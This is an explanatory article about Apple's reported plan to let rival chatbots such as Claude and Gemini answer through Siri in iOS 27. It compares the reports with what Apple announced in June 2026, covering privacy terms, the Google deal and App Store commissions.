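# Siri Extensions: the reported plan to open Siri to rival chatbots in iOS 27, and what Apple shipped

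## Siri, ChatGPT and the Gemini deal before March 2026

Extensions is a reported Apple system that would let chatbot apps from the App Store, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer requests made through Siri, Apple's assistant. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported the plan in March 2026 and expected it in iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. Apple never announced it. In June 2026, the company presented a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI and a standalone Siri app. The first releases of iOS 27 kept OpenAI's ChatGPT as the only outside chatbot in Siri.

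Since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, Siri has been able to pass a request to ChatGPT and show its answer. Apple also has an agreement with Google under which Gemini technology helps run Siri itself. The March 2026 plan would have extended the ChatGPT arrangement to other companies' chatbots and left the Google agreement unchanged.

### Siri and Apple Intelligence

Siri takes spoken or typed requests to set timers, add events to a calendar and answer questions, including how to use Apple products. *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (MacDailyNews, 2024) reprinted Apple's guide to Siri as of the iOS 18.2 launch. In one example, a user asks how the San Francisco Giants are doing this season, asks when they play next, and then tells Siri to add that to the calendar. Siri identifies which game the user means.

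The ability to follow a conversation in this way came with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features. Apple (2024) introduced it on June 10, 2024, as a system that combines generative models with "personal context", meaning information on the device about its owner, such as messages, appointments, photos and files. Besides the changes to Siri, the set includes Writing Tools, which rewrites, proofreads and summarizes text; Image Playground, which makes pictures from a description; and visual intelligence, which gives information about whatever the user points the iPhone's camera at.

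Many of the models behind these features run on the device. For requests that need a larger model, Apple uses its own servers, a service it calls Private Cloud Compute. In the press release for iOS 18.2, Apple (2024) promised that these servers never store a user's data or share it with Apple, and that independent experts can inspect the code. Questions sent to ChatGPT go to another company, so Apple added consent prompts and separate privacy terms for them.

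The more ambitious half of the 2024 announcement took much longer. At the June event, Apple demonstrated a Siri that could find a mother's flight details in an email, check them against live flight tracking and recall a lunch plan from a text message. When iOS 18.2 came out, Apple still said these abilities were months away. They had not arrived by late March 2026, according to *iOS 27*, an article by the Apple news site 9to5Mac about the Gurman report.

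### One request through the ChatGPT handoff

At Apple's 2024 event, transcribed in *Keynote (ASL)*, software chief Craig Federighi explained why Apple was adding an outside chatbot. He said some tasks call for broad world knowledge or specialized expertise, and Apple wanted people to be able to use the models that offer it without switching between tools. He said Apple would start with the best of them, ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

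The handoff required an Apple Intelligence device, which at launch meant an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16, an iPad with an A17 Pro or M1 chip or later, or a Mac with an M1 or later. According to the December 12, 2025 version of Apple's terms for the feature, *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the extension is off by default, and nothing goes to ChatGPT until the user enables it. Users could do so in Settings or when a Siri request first called for it. Apple's set-up instructions, reproduced by MacDailyNews in *How to use ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence on iPhone* (2024), let users enable ChatGPT without an account or sign in to an existing one. Users had to be at least 13, or older where their country's law required it.

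Suppose an owner has done this and asks Siri what to buy an uncle who is turning 70 and loves to fish, a sample request from Apple's user guide. Siri first checks whether the request explicitly calls for ChatGPT. It doesn't, so Siri analyzes the request again to judge whether ChatGPT might have useful results. Apple's terms don't give the criteria for that judgment. If Siri decides ChatGPT might help, it asks whether the owner wants to use it. If the owner agrees, Siri sends ChatGPT the question and presents the reply itself, so the owner never has to open the ChatGPT app. Otherwise, the question stays with Siri.

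Users could skip the permission prompt by beginning a request with "Ask ChatGPT to", which sent it directly to ChatGPT. They could also turn off a setting named Confirm ChatGPT Requests, after which Siri could forward questions without asking. Apple told users that Siri would always ask before sending a photo or file, for instance when they wanted recipes based on a picture of fruit or a summary of a lease agreement.

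This was a little looser than the description at the outset. OpenAI (2024), announcing the partnership on the day of the keynote, wrote that Apple would ask users before sending any question. In the released version that held only for questions in which the user had not named ChatGPT, and only while the confirmation setting stayed on. (With Siri AI in iOS 27, as OpenAI's help pages explain, the setting is no longer available.)

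Siri was the best-known way to use ChatGPT, but it was also available in Writing Tools and visual intelligence. Writing Tools gained a function called Compose, which let users have ChatGPT draft text or create images to go with it. With visual intelligence, a user could point the camera at a complicated diagram in class notes and ask ChatGPT to explain it. Each of these features had its own prompt asking whether to use ChatGPT.

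### What data the handoff sent, and on what terms

The request went to ChatGPT, along with any document or photo the user had agreed to attach. Under the December 2025 terms, the device also sent the current time zone, country, device type, language and the name of the feature in use. Apple hid the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from ChatGPT but supplied a general location estimated from it. The stated purposes for sharing the location included preventing fraud and complying with the law.

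The published list had grown since May 2025. That month's edition of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* said that for users without an account, only the request, its attachments and the user's general location would go to ChatGPT. It did not mention time zone, device type or the other items. The two editions do not show whether Apple began sending more data between May and December or described more fully what it had been sending all along.

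*AppleStorm*, a 2025 Black Hat talk on the privacy risks of Apple Intelligence, presented outside security researchers' analysis of its network traffic. The slides show ChatGPT requests being relayed through Apple's servers instead of going straight from the device to OpenAI. This fits Apple's promise about IP addresses, since a relay can hide them from OpenAI. The researchers also found that the system sent duplicates of some ChatGPT requests to Siri's own search service.

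What OpenAI could do with a question depended on whether the user had signed in.

When people used ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI received nothing tied to their Apple Account. Apple's terms required OpenAI to process the request only to answer it, not to store the request or reply unless a law required it, and not to train its models on either. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* contains matching commitments. It also says that if a user continued a conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website, OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applied from then on.

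When a user connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary policy applied from the first question, and the user gave up most of the stricter privacy terms that applied without an account. OpenAI could log the request, attachments and session history and, depending on the user's account settings, train its models on them. In return, the user's requests were saved in their ChatGPT history, and paid subscribers could use the advanced features more often.

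Apple also recorded how many requests a user sent to ChatGPT and roughly how large the requests and replies were, which it said it needed to run the service and prevent fraud. When a question came through Siri, Apple collected information about the request too. It might also log audio recordings and transcripts from users who had opted in to a program for improving Siri. Apple said it tied none of this to the user's Apple Account.

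### The promise of other chatbots

Apple used the word "Extensions" before the 2026 plan. MacRumors' *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT*, a guide to iOS 18.2, places ChatGPT under the heading "Extensions" in the iPhone's Settings. An early Apple privacy text, reproduced by 9to5Mac, used the phrase "ChatGPT integration", but Apple's instructions from December 2024 refer to the "ChatGPT extension". The term also appears in Shortcuts, an app for chaining actions together. According to the iOS 26 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Shortcuts users could choose between a model on the device, a model on Private Cloud Compute and an "Extension Model", which was ChatGPT. The word's appearance in a menu is therefore poor evidence of a new system. In March 2026, Gurman described a plan to let other chatbots appear under a heading that iPhone owners had been able to see for more than a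 year.

A plural heading with a single entry suggests that Apple expected to add other chatbots alongside ChatGPT, and Apple said so in 2024. "We also intend to add support for other AI models in the future," Apple executive Craig Federighi told the keynote audience. Chance Miller's 9to5Mac article *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini* reported on an interview later that day, in which Federighi said he thought people would come to prefer different models for different work, perhaps one for creative writing and another for coding. He wanted to let them "bring a model of their choice". He named Google Gemini as a possible addition, then added that there was "nothing to announce right now, but that's our direction".

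These were statements of intent, with no date, no list of companies and no account of how a chatbot would qualify. But the head of Apple's software division made them on the record, and they make the 2026 report easier to believe, since Gurman was describing something Apple had publicly said it wanted.

Apple had not added a second chatbot by March 2026, when 9to5Mac wrote that the plan to add providers such as Gemini "never happened". The AppleStorm slides also describe ChatGPT as the only extension of Apple Intelligence. Apple does seem to have tried to add another, since MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* mentions earlier work on a deal that would have let Siri hand queries to Gemini. Competitors objected to ChatGPT being the only outside chatbot, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over it.

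### The Gemini deal

Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (November 5, 2025) reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, to help run the long-promised overhaul of Siri. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. According to Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the model Apple was then using for its cloud features had 150 billion, an eighth as many. Google's model would take over summarizing information and planning the steps of complex tasks in Siri.

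Apple and Google confirmed a multi-year collaboration on January 12, 2026, in a joint statement published by Google (2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would build on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. The first results would include a more personalized Siri that year. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute.

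The statement contains no price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms and repeated its own earlier figure of about $1 billion a year. That figure came from unnamed people who spoke before the parties had signed, so it is best read as a well-informed estimate. The deal's existence and general outline are more certain because both companies confirmed them.

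### Powering Siri and answering through Siri

AppleInsider (2026) corrected some early coverage at the time that took the January agreement to mean Apple was giving up on Siri and handing its users to Gemini. The mistake is understandable because "Gemini" names both a family of models and a chatbot app. When a Gemini model runs Siri, the user is still asking Siri, rather than using Siri to reach the Gemini chatbot.

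| | Gemini-based model that powers Siri | ChatGPT, answering through Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Helps Siri interpret and carry out requests | Answers a particular question that Siri passes on |
| What the user sees | Siri | An answer from ChatGPT, by name |
| Who chooses it | Apple | The user, who enables it and can turn it off |
| Where the request goes | Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute | OpenAI, by way of Apple's servers |
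| Privacy terms | Apple's | Apple's conditions for OpenAI, or OpenAI's own policy for users who sign in |

According to Neowin's summary, Apple meant to treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier and not mention its part in Siri to iPhone users. The January statement ended any secrecy about Google's role, but Siri remained Apple's product. When Apple presented the rebuilt assistant in June 2026, Federighi said that the company used "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

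Federighi's 2024 remark about letting users "bring a model of their choice" could fit either column, but he was answering questions about ChatGPT in Siri. It therefore belongs in the right-hand column, with the chatbots that users reach through Siri, and so does the March 2026 plan. Under that plan, an iPhone owner with the Claude app could have sent Claude a question through Siri, while Siri kept running on the model Apple had picked. Google could have appeared in both columns, because an owner could have used Siri, which Google's technology helped to run, to send a question to Google's own Gemini app.

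## What Bloomberg reported on March 26 and 29, 2026

Mark Gurman described the plan in a Bloomberg news report on March 26 and in his Bloomberg newsletter, *Power On*, on March 29. Almost everything known in March about how Extensions would work came from the news report. The newsletter added a detail about the App Store and Gurman's explanation of why Apple would want such a system.

### The March 26 report

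Gurman reported that Apple was building tools to let chatbot apps from the App Store answer requests made through Siri. According to MacRumors, a person with the Claude or Gemini app would be able to send that app questions through Siri, much as people already did with ChatGPT. Akash Sriram of Reuters, summarizing the report the same day, wrote that users would choose which service handled each request.

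With Extensions, 9to5Mac explained, Apple would also let chatbots into Siri through one system instead of striking a separate deal with each maker. The makers would have to update their apps to support it after Apple announced it. Apple had just taken a similar approach with CarPlay, which puts iPhone apps on a car's screen. iOS 26.4, released that same week, let chatbots work in CarPlay for the first time if their developers updated the apps.

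iPhone owners would pick the services they wanted under "Extensions", in the Apple Intelligence and Siri section of Settings. MacRumors wrote that Apple would provide download links for chatbot apps, and 9to5Mac that the menu would lead to a new section of the App Store.

The system would come to iPhones, iPads and Macs with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. It would work in Siri, the planned Siri app and other Apple Intelligence features. The March coverage did not name the other features, but on May 5, 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* mentioned generating and editing text and images.

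Cult of Mac's *Siri could become Apple's gateway to every AI* quotes Gurman as writing that Apple was "dropping ChatGPT as the exclusive outside partner in Apple Intelligence and Siri". He meant that OpenAI's ChatGPT would no longer be the only outside chatbot, not that Apple was dropping it altogether. He expected Apple to announce the change on June 8, in the opening keynote of its Worldwide Developers Conference.

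### The March 29 newsletter

Gurman wrote in *Power On* that the App Store would have a dedicated Extensions section, "a marketplace of sorts for third-party AI integrations", as quoted in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature*. 9to5Mac had already mentioned a new App Store section on March 26, so the newsletter mainly added the comparison with a marketplace.

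The same MacRumors article describes a Siri app that would take typed and spoken requests and keep past conversations, much like the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. It attributes those details to Gurman's reporting from the week before. On March 26, 9to5Mac also described the app as something Gurman had reported separately. Reports of the app therefore predate the newsletter, and the March 26 report added that Extensions would work inside it.

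Tom's Guide's *iOS 27's 'extensions' could be the start of a true AI App Store* reports Gurman's view that Apple had effectively conceded the AI race and was relying on its platform and loyal customers. Outside chatbots could add abilities faster than Apple could build them. Apple would still need its own AI for marketing and new products, and Siri's delays had already affected the launch of a home device and smart glasses. iClarified's *Apple's iOS 27 to Create 'AI App Store' for Third-Party Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar strategy, in which Apple would build in enough of its own AI to keep customers from leaving for Android and use Siri as a gateway to more advanced services.

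These are one reporter's judgments about Apple's position, and they would hold or fail whether or not Extensions ever shipped.

### How strong the evidence was

The best evidence for the plan is a sentence Gurman found in the Settings app of a test version of Apple's software: "Extensions allow agents from installed apps to work with Siri". The sentence goes on to mention the Siri app and other features on the device. The phrase "installed apps" matters because ChatGPT, the one entry already under the Extensions heading, did not depend on an app from the App Store.

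The sentence shows only that Apple had written a description of the feature and put it in software it was testing. It does not name any chatbot or give a release date. People outside Apple could not look for the sentence themselves, because the first test version for developers was not due until June.

Most of the remaining detail comes from people Bloomberg did not name. Sriram described them as "people familiar with the matter" and noted that Apple did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One reason to take the March report seriously is that Bloomberg also relied on unnamed people for its report on the Google deal, which the companies later confirmed. But AppleInsider pointed out that a similar rumor in 2025 had placed the feature in what became iOS 26, and it did not arrive.

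The announcement date was only an expectation, because Apple had confirmed that its conference would run from June 8 to June 12 but had not said what it would present. Sriram and Cult of Mac warned that the plans could change. In mid-June, after Apple had left Extensions out of the keynote, Gurman still said the feature was coming, according to Apple World Today's *Apple will allow third-party AI chatbots to integrate with a Siri AI* (2026).

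The table gives the date and basis of each claim. "Bloomberg's sources" means the unnamed people behind the March 26 report.

| Claim | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots from installed apps would work with Siri and the Siri app | March 26 | Settings text in a test version, and Bloomberg's sources |
| Users would choose services under Extensions in Settings | March 26 | Bloomberg's sources; the Settings text supports the existence of the menu |
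| Settings would link to chatbot apps in a new App Store section | March 26 | Bloomberg's sources |
| The App Store section would be "a marketplace of sorts" | March 29 | Gurman's description |
| Developers would have to update their apps | March 26 | Bloomberg's sources |
| The Siri app would offer text, voice and past conversations | Reported by March 26, repeated March 29 | Gurman's reporting; the Settings text supports only the app's existence |
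| The system would come to iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 | March 26 | Bloomberg's sources, about a future release |
| OpenAI would lose its exclusive place | March 26 | Bloomberg's sources |
| Apple would announce the system on June 8 | March 26 | Expectation |

### A question for Claude, from installation to answer

Suppose an iPhone owner wants to ask Claude why a sourdough loaf keeps collapsing. Gurman reported some of the steps for sending the question to Claude and returning the answer. Other steps are inferences from how the ChatGPT handoff worked.

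1. The owner installs the Claude app from the App Store, perhaps through a link in Settings. Gurman reported this.
2. Anthropic updates the app to support Extensions, and the owner installs the new version. Gurman reported that developers would have to make this change.
3. The owner selects Claude under Extensions in Settings. Gurman reported the menu. It is an inference that Claude would stay off until then, as ChatGPT does.
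4. The owner says, "Ask Claude why my sourdough keeps collapsing." Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT*, citing Gurman, explained that users would have to specify which AI they wanted. The exact phrase is an inference from "Ask ChatGPT to".
5. Siri passes the question on. Gurman reported this much. It is an inference that naming Claude would skip the permission prompt, as naming ChatGPT does.
6. Claude writes the answer on Anthropic's own service. Tom's Guide wrote that a request for Gemini would go to the actual Gemini service, and it is a short inference that Claude would work the same way.
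7. Siri shows the answer under Claude's name, and the owner never opens the Claude app. This is an inference from MacRumors' comparison with the ChatGPT feature.

Choosing a chatbot is easy in this example because the owner names Claude. If the owner asked about the bread without naming a chatbot, and Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were all switched on, Siri would have to pick one, show a list or answer by itself. If Tom's Guide was right that users would always have to specify a chatbot, Siri might never suggest Claude.

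### What the reports left open

Neither report made clear whether users could set one chatbot as the default. AppleInsider speculated that a user might assign Claude to certain tasks, such as coding. It also noted that ChatGPT's future in Siri was unclear. Apple might keep the built-in version alongside the new system, or remove it and let OpenAI return through its app on the same terms as other companies.

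The March coverage left a larger gap on privacy, because it describes no privacy rule that every participating app had to accept. Apple's privacy conditions for ChatGPT applied only to OpenAI, so a system designed to avoid separate deals would need such a rule, or something like it, to bind Anthropic, Google and any smaller developer.

AppleInsider described Extensions as a separate system that uses APIs, the interfaces programs use to work with each other, to reach AI tools inside installed apps. If Siri gave a question to the Claude app and the app then contacted Anthropic directly, the question, unlike ChatGPT requests, might not pass through Apple's servers, and Anthropic could see the user's IP address. The reports don't establish whether Apple planned to do it this way.

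They also don't specify whether outside chatbots would receive any personal context. This hardly matters for the sourdough question, but if the owner asked Claude whether there was time to bake before a dinner on Saturday, a useful answer might depend on the owner's calendar. Siri could send Claude the relevant appointment, ask before sending it, or pass on only the words of the question. The choice would affect how useful outside chatbots were and how much their makers learned about their users.

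Tom's Guide listed Alexa, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Grok as candidates already in the App Store, but could not tell whether all of them would be eligible or whether Apple would have to approve each one. An approval requirement would let Apple keep some chatbots out, which would matter especially to a company that competes with Apple or is suing it.

The supported devices and release date were also uncertain. On March 29, MacRumors did not know whether the Siri app would run on every iPhone that could install iOS 27 or only on an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Tom's Guide noted that Apple had spread earlier Apple Intelligence features over several updates, so Extensions might come in a later version of iOS 27, as late as spring 2027.

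### Apple's share of chatbot subscriptions

Gurman also reported a commercial motive. Apple takes a commission on subscriptions that people buy inside App Store apps, so it could earn more if Extensions led more people to pay for chatbots. Sriram wrote only that the change "could" bring in more revenue, while iClarified, describing the later newsletter, wrote that Apple planned to take 30 percent of subscriptions.

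The 30 percent rate applies only at first. Under the standard terms in Apple's *Auto-renewable subscriptions*, a developer receives 70 percent of the price during a subscriber's first year and 85 percent after that, minus taxes. Anthropic charges $20 a month in the United States for Claude Pro, its basic paid plan for individuals. App Pricing Lab, which tracks prices in the App Store, recorded the same monthly price there on March 21, five days before Gurman's report. For one subscriber who pays through the App Store, the sum before tax is:

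| | Apple's commission | Apple's share per month | Anthropic's share per month | Apple's share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | $6 | $14 | $72 |
| Later years | 15% | $3 | $17 | $36 |

Over two years, Apple would receive $108 of the $480 the subscriber paid. App Pricing Lab listed Claude's top monthly plan at $249.99, from which Apple would receive about $75 a month in the first year. In the European Union, where Apple (2026) introduced new rates on October 1, the standard commission is 26 percent in the first year and 15 percent afterward. On a pre-tax price equivalent to $20, Apple would receive $5.20 a month in the first year.

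However, only additional subscriptions would count as a gain from Extensions. Anthropic was already selling Claude Pro through the App Store, and Apple was already collecting a share of ChatGPT subscriptions sold there, as Cult of Mac noted. If a Claude subscriber merely started asking questions through Siri, Apple's income from that person would not change.

The gain would also have to be very large to matter to a company Apple's size. Apple's services business brought in $30.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026). At $18 a quarter from each first-year Claude Pro subscriber, Apple would need about 17 million new subscribers to raise that revenue by 1 percent.

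In the United States, developers can avoid the commission because a court order that Epic Games won against Apple lets them direct customers to outside payment pages. Apple has collected nothing on those purchases since April 2025, so it would receive nothing if the owner in the example followed a link from the Claude app and subscribed on Anthropic's website. *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments* (Moon, 2026) reported the company's proposal in August. On a $20 plan, the cut would be $1 to $3 a month. The Supreme Court will hear arguments in the dispute on January 11, 2027, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

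Pressure on this income may have made new subscriptions more attractive to Apple. MacRumors cited an estimate by the analytics company Appfigures that Apple's US commission revenue had fallen 18 percent since the start of 2026. But the same court order limits how much Apple could recover through Extensions, because it gives American chatbot makers a reason to sell subscriptions on their own websites.

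Technology writer Paul Thurrott wrote in *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI* that the plan made sense because Apple could then charge chatbot makers "garbage fees" on subscriptions started on its platforms. Apple said when it announced the new European rates that its commissions reflect the many ways it creates value for developers' apps.

Thurrott's objection is really to the App Store commission, which chatbot makers were already paying. The March coverage mentions no extra charge for appearing in Siri. The objection would be stronger if Extensions made appearing in Siri important to a chatbot's success, because developers would then find it harder to stay out of the App Store. Commission may not have been Apple's main motive, though. Tom's Guide's account of the newsletter also mentions iPhone sales, Apple's largest source of revenue, which a wider choice of chatbots could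 help protect.

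## May and June 2026: a wider plan, then no announcement

On May 5, 2026, about five weeks before Apple's developer conference, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let people choose another company's model for Writing Tools and Image Playground in iOS 27, as well as for Siri. Like the March report, it relied on unnamed people who knew of the plans. Apple did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

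### Writing Tools, Image Playground and separate voices

ChatGPT was already available in Writing Tools, through Compose, and in Image Playground, where iOS 26 had added ChatGPT styles, according to iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own 'Siri Replacement'*. Under the May plan, it would become one option among several. iClarified's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes a Settings page where users would assign services to particular tasks, with Apple's own models still available. An iPhone owner might have used Claude to shorten a cover letter and Gemini to draw a party invitation, while still asking Siri everyday questions.

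Bloomberg reported that Apple had already tested such integrations internally with at least Google and Anthropic. The March coverage had mentioned their chatbots, Gemini and Claude, only as examples. The tests don't show that either company had agreed to join.

Users would also be able to give different models different voices. Bloomberg, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* (2026), wrote that Apple's own system could answer in one voice and a model such as Claude in another. AppleInsider's *iPhone users will get to select a preferred AI model* (2026) says the purpose was to let people hear quickly whose AI was handling a request. Voices wouldn't help in Writing Tools or Image Playground, where the result is text or a picture, and the coverage doesn't explain how Apple would label those results.

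The March reports did not specify whether users could make one chatbot their default. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* reported that they could for features such as Writing Tools and Image Playground. But in the passages that other outlets quoted, Bloomberg wrote only that users could "select" or "choose" models, so "default" may be MacRumors' interpretation.

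### A second message from the Settings app

Gurman again quoted Apple's test software. In March, the message in Settings had described "agents from installed apps" that would work with Siri, the Siri app and other features. The May message, which 9to5Mac reproduced, described Extensions as a way to "access generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand" in Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground.

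| | March message | May message |
|---|---|---|
| What the apps supply | "Agents" | "Generative AI capabilities" |
| Where people use it | Siri, the Siri app and other features | Siri, Writing Tools, Image Playground "and more" |
| When it runs | Not stated | "On demand" |
| Where it comes from | Installed apps | Installed apps |

"Agents" usually means AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. "Generative AI capabilities" implies less, since a model that produces text or images on request would qualify. Apple may have narrowed the feature, or it may have replaced a technical word with a description that more iPhone owners would understand. Both messages may also have been in the software at once, on different screens.

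"On demand" suggests that people would use an outside model when they wanted it. That is closer to the ChatGPT handoff than to a permanent replacement for Apple's models, which is another reason to be careful with MacRumors' word "default".

Both messages contain the phrase "installed apps", which is their most useful clue to how the system might have handled personal data.

### Privacy and responsibility without a negotiated deal

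Apple had negotiated its privacy terms for ChatGPT only with OpenAI. 9to5Mac's *Apple still has more iOS 27 and watchOS 27 features* (2026) inferred that chatbots in the new system would probably lack the same privacy guarantee, since their makers would not be Apple's partners.

iDrop News expected the opposite. It reasoned that ChatGPT works in Siri without the ChatGPT app, that Claude and Gemini would probably work in the same way, and that iOS would therefore send them requests anonymously unless the user signed in. The reasoning starts from a doubtful premise, because both of Apple's messages refer to installed apps. Someone who installs the Claude app has normally signed in to Claude, and Anthropic could then connect a request with that person's account.

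9to5Mac's inference is the stronger of the two, but it isn't certain either. Apple could still have set common privacy rules and relayed requests through its own servers. It would lose the chance to tailor terms to a particular company and, presumably, some of the close contact that comes with a single partner.

The change would have mattered most to people who use ChatGPT through Siri without an account, since the stricter terms apply only to them.

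Adding Writing Tools, however, increases the privacy risk. A person can ask Siri about a medical condition without giving a name or a date, but a model can't shorten an email to a doctor without receiving the email itself. Similarly, an image feature needs the photo if the user wants to edit a picture of a friend. Extensions would have let more companies receive more of this material.

Apple planned to display disclaimers saying that it is not responsible for what outside models produce. AppleInsider treated this as usual for Apple, so the disclaimers alone are weak evidence of a new policy. The larger difference is that Apple chose OpenAI and could take up problems with it under their agreement, whereas with Extensions the iPhone owner would choose from a list of models that Apple might have checked only in general terms. If Claude rewrote a rental contract in Writing Tools and got the deposit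 wrong, the mistake would appear inside an Apple feature, but Apple's position would be that the user should take it up with Anthropic.

Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) argues that Apple should offer the choice anyway, provided it makes clear that data is going to another company. It concedes that chatbots' privacy options are hard to find and rarely on by default. A prompt from Apple would show users where a request was going but would not change those settings.

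### June 8: Siri AI, and no Extensions

At the conference, Apple presented Siri AI, which it described as an entirely new version of Siri (Apple, 2026). It can search a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, take actions in apps and look up current information on the web. Apple also introduced the Siri app that Gurman had reported, which syncs past conversations across a user's devices. Developers could begin testing that day, and a public beta would follow later in the year, at first only in English.

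Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model. Apple would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the European Union at first, although Mac and Vision Pro owners there would get it. People in China would have to wait for regulatory approval.

Apple's overview of the event, *WWDC26* (2026), does not mention Extensions or ChatGPT. Neither do its separate press releases on Siri AI, Apple Intelligence and developer tools. Tom's Guide's *7 things the leaks got wrong about Apple's WWDC 2026 keynote* (2026) counts Extensions among the rumored features that Apple left out.

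Apple did announce its own versions of the services that outside models were supposed to provide. Siri AI would use the web to answer general questions, which had been ChatGPT's main use in Siri. Siri would also write a first draft from a description, much as ChatGPT did in Compose. Apple (2026) said Image Playground would make photorealistic pictures with a new model on Private Cloud Compute. Apple could still add other companies' models later, but iPhone owners would need them for fewer tasks.

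Apple announced neither Extensions nor any partners for it, but some websites reported otherwise. FindSkill's guide *WWDC 2026* (2026) lists Extensions among the day's announcements and calls it the feature "almost nobody predicted", although Bloomberg had predicted it twice. Other pages from around June 8 name launch partners. The FindSkill guide also relies on "reporting" for the list of iPhones that would run Siri AI, even though Apple's press release gives the models. This suggests that at least part of the guide came from rumors published before the event.

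### Claude and Gemini inside apps: the LanguageModel protocol

On the same day, Apple (2026) told developers that they could use "models of their choice, like Claude and Gemini", through what it called the new language model protocol. A protocol is a set of requirements that software must meet so that other software can work with it. This one is part of Foundation Models, Apple's framework for building AI features into apps, and is separate from Extensions, though the two are easy to confuse.

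Apple's documentation, *LanguageModel* (2026), and a talk by Apple engineer Christopher Webb, *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), explain how it works. Take a recipe app whose developer wants a button that suggests a substitute for eggs:

1. A model provider, such as Anthropic, publishes a package of code that meets the protocol's requirements. Webb said that Anthropic and Google would soon release theirs.
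2. The recipe app's developer adds the package to the app.
3. When someone taps the button, the app opens a session with Claude and sends the request.
4. A component called an executor translates the request into the form Claude expects and passes the answer back to the app.

The developer can replace Claude with Apple's own model by changing the model named in the session. Using Claude in an app does not make it available in Siri. The person cooking may not know that the recipe app uses Claude, so Webb urged developers to explain the privacy implications of the model they choose, adding that "your users deserve to know which they're getting".

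In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Models framework* (2026), a developer asked whether Siri AI could use a model added in this way or whether the model would work only inside the app. An Apple engineer replied with a link to Webb's talk, which never mentions Siri, so the reply does not clearly rule this out. But the documentation describes only sessions that an app starts for itself, and Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* lists the framework separately from App Intents, which apps use to connect to Siri.

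| | LanguageModel protocol | App Intents | Extensions, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it connects | An app to a language model | An app's content and actions to Siri | A chatbot app to Siri and other Apple features |
| Who chooses the outside model | The app's developer | Nobody, since it doesn't require one | The iPhone owner |
| Where the person makes the request | In the developer's app | In Siri | In Siri, Writing Tools or Image Playground |
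| Position on June 8 | Announced | Announced, as an update | Not announced |

In the recipe example, App Intents would let Siri find or open a saved recipe, but it would not give Claude the role ChatGPT has in Siri.

### What the first test versions contained

Developers could install a test version of iOS 27 on June 8, but Siri AI had a waiting list. On June 24, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) described a menu in the new Siri app. Users could hold a finger on the text field and tap "Ask…" to choose between Siri, the default, and ChatGPT.

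The menu shows that Apple had built a way to switch between assistants inside the Siri app, but not that it meant to add a third, since two options are enough to justify a menu. Anyone with the test software and access to Siri AI could check this finding, unlike the Settings messages that Gurman quoted in the spring.

Gurman had given a fuller account ten days earlier. According to iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri* (2026), he reported that the first test version contained underlying support for Extensions. Apple had built a Settings panel and an App Store section for compatible chatbots, but used its servers to keep the panel switched off. This would let Apple turn the panel on later without a software update.

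Accounts of the newsletter differ slightly on what outsiders could see. MacRumors' *These Three Unannounced iOS 27 and watchOS 27 Features Are Still Coming* (2026) described the support as "present and visible" in the first test version. iClarified wrote that the menu for choosing a chatbot worked in Apple's internal versions. Mendes's article shows that outsiders could see the menu by June 24. In June, the only evidence for the panel and the store section was still Gurman's reporting.

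### Gurman's account of June 14

In the same newsletter, six days after the keynote, Gurman reported that Apple had discussed the new system with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The talks covered an entitlement, a permission Apple grants to a particular app to use a restricted part of the operating system. Each company would have to apply for one and build support for it into its app.

This detail partly resolves the question from March of whether Apple would have to approve each chatbot. Because Apple could refuse applications for the entitlement, Extensions would have been less open than the word "marketplace" implied. The entitlement would also have given Apple an obvious place to set privacy conditions. Gurman did not report what the conditions were, or whether Apple had spoken to smaller companies.

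Apple was also working to move ChatGPT to the new system, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI would then have taken part through its app and an entitlement, like its competitors, and the special arrangement from 2024 would presumably have ended. 9to5Mac noted that nothing had come of this yet.

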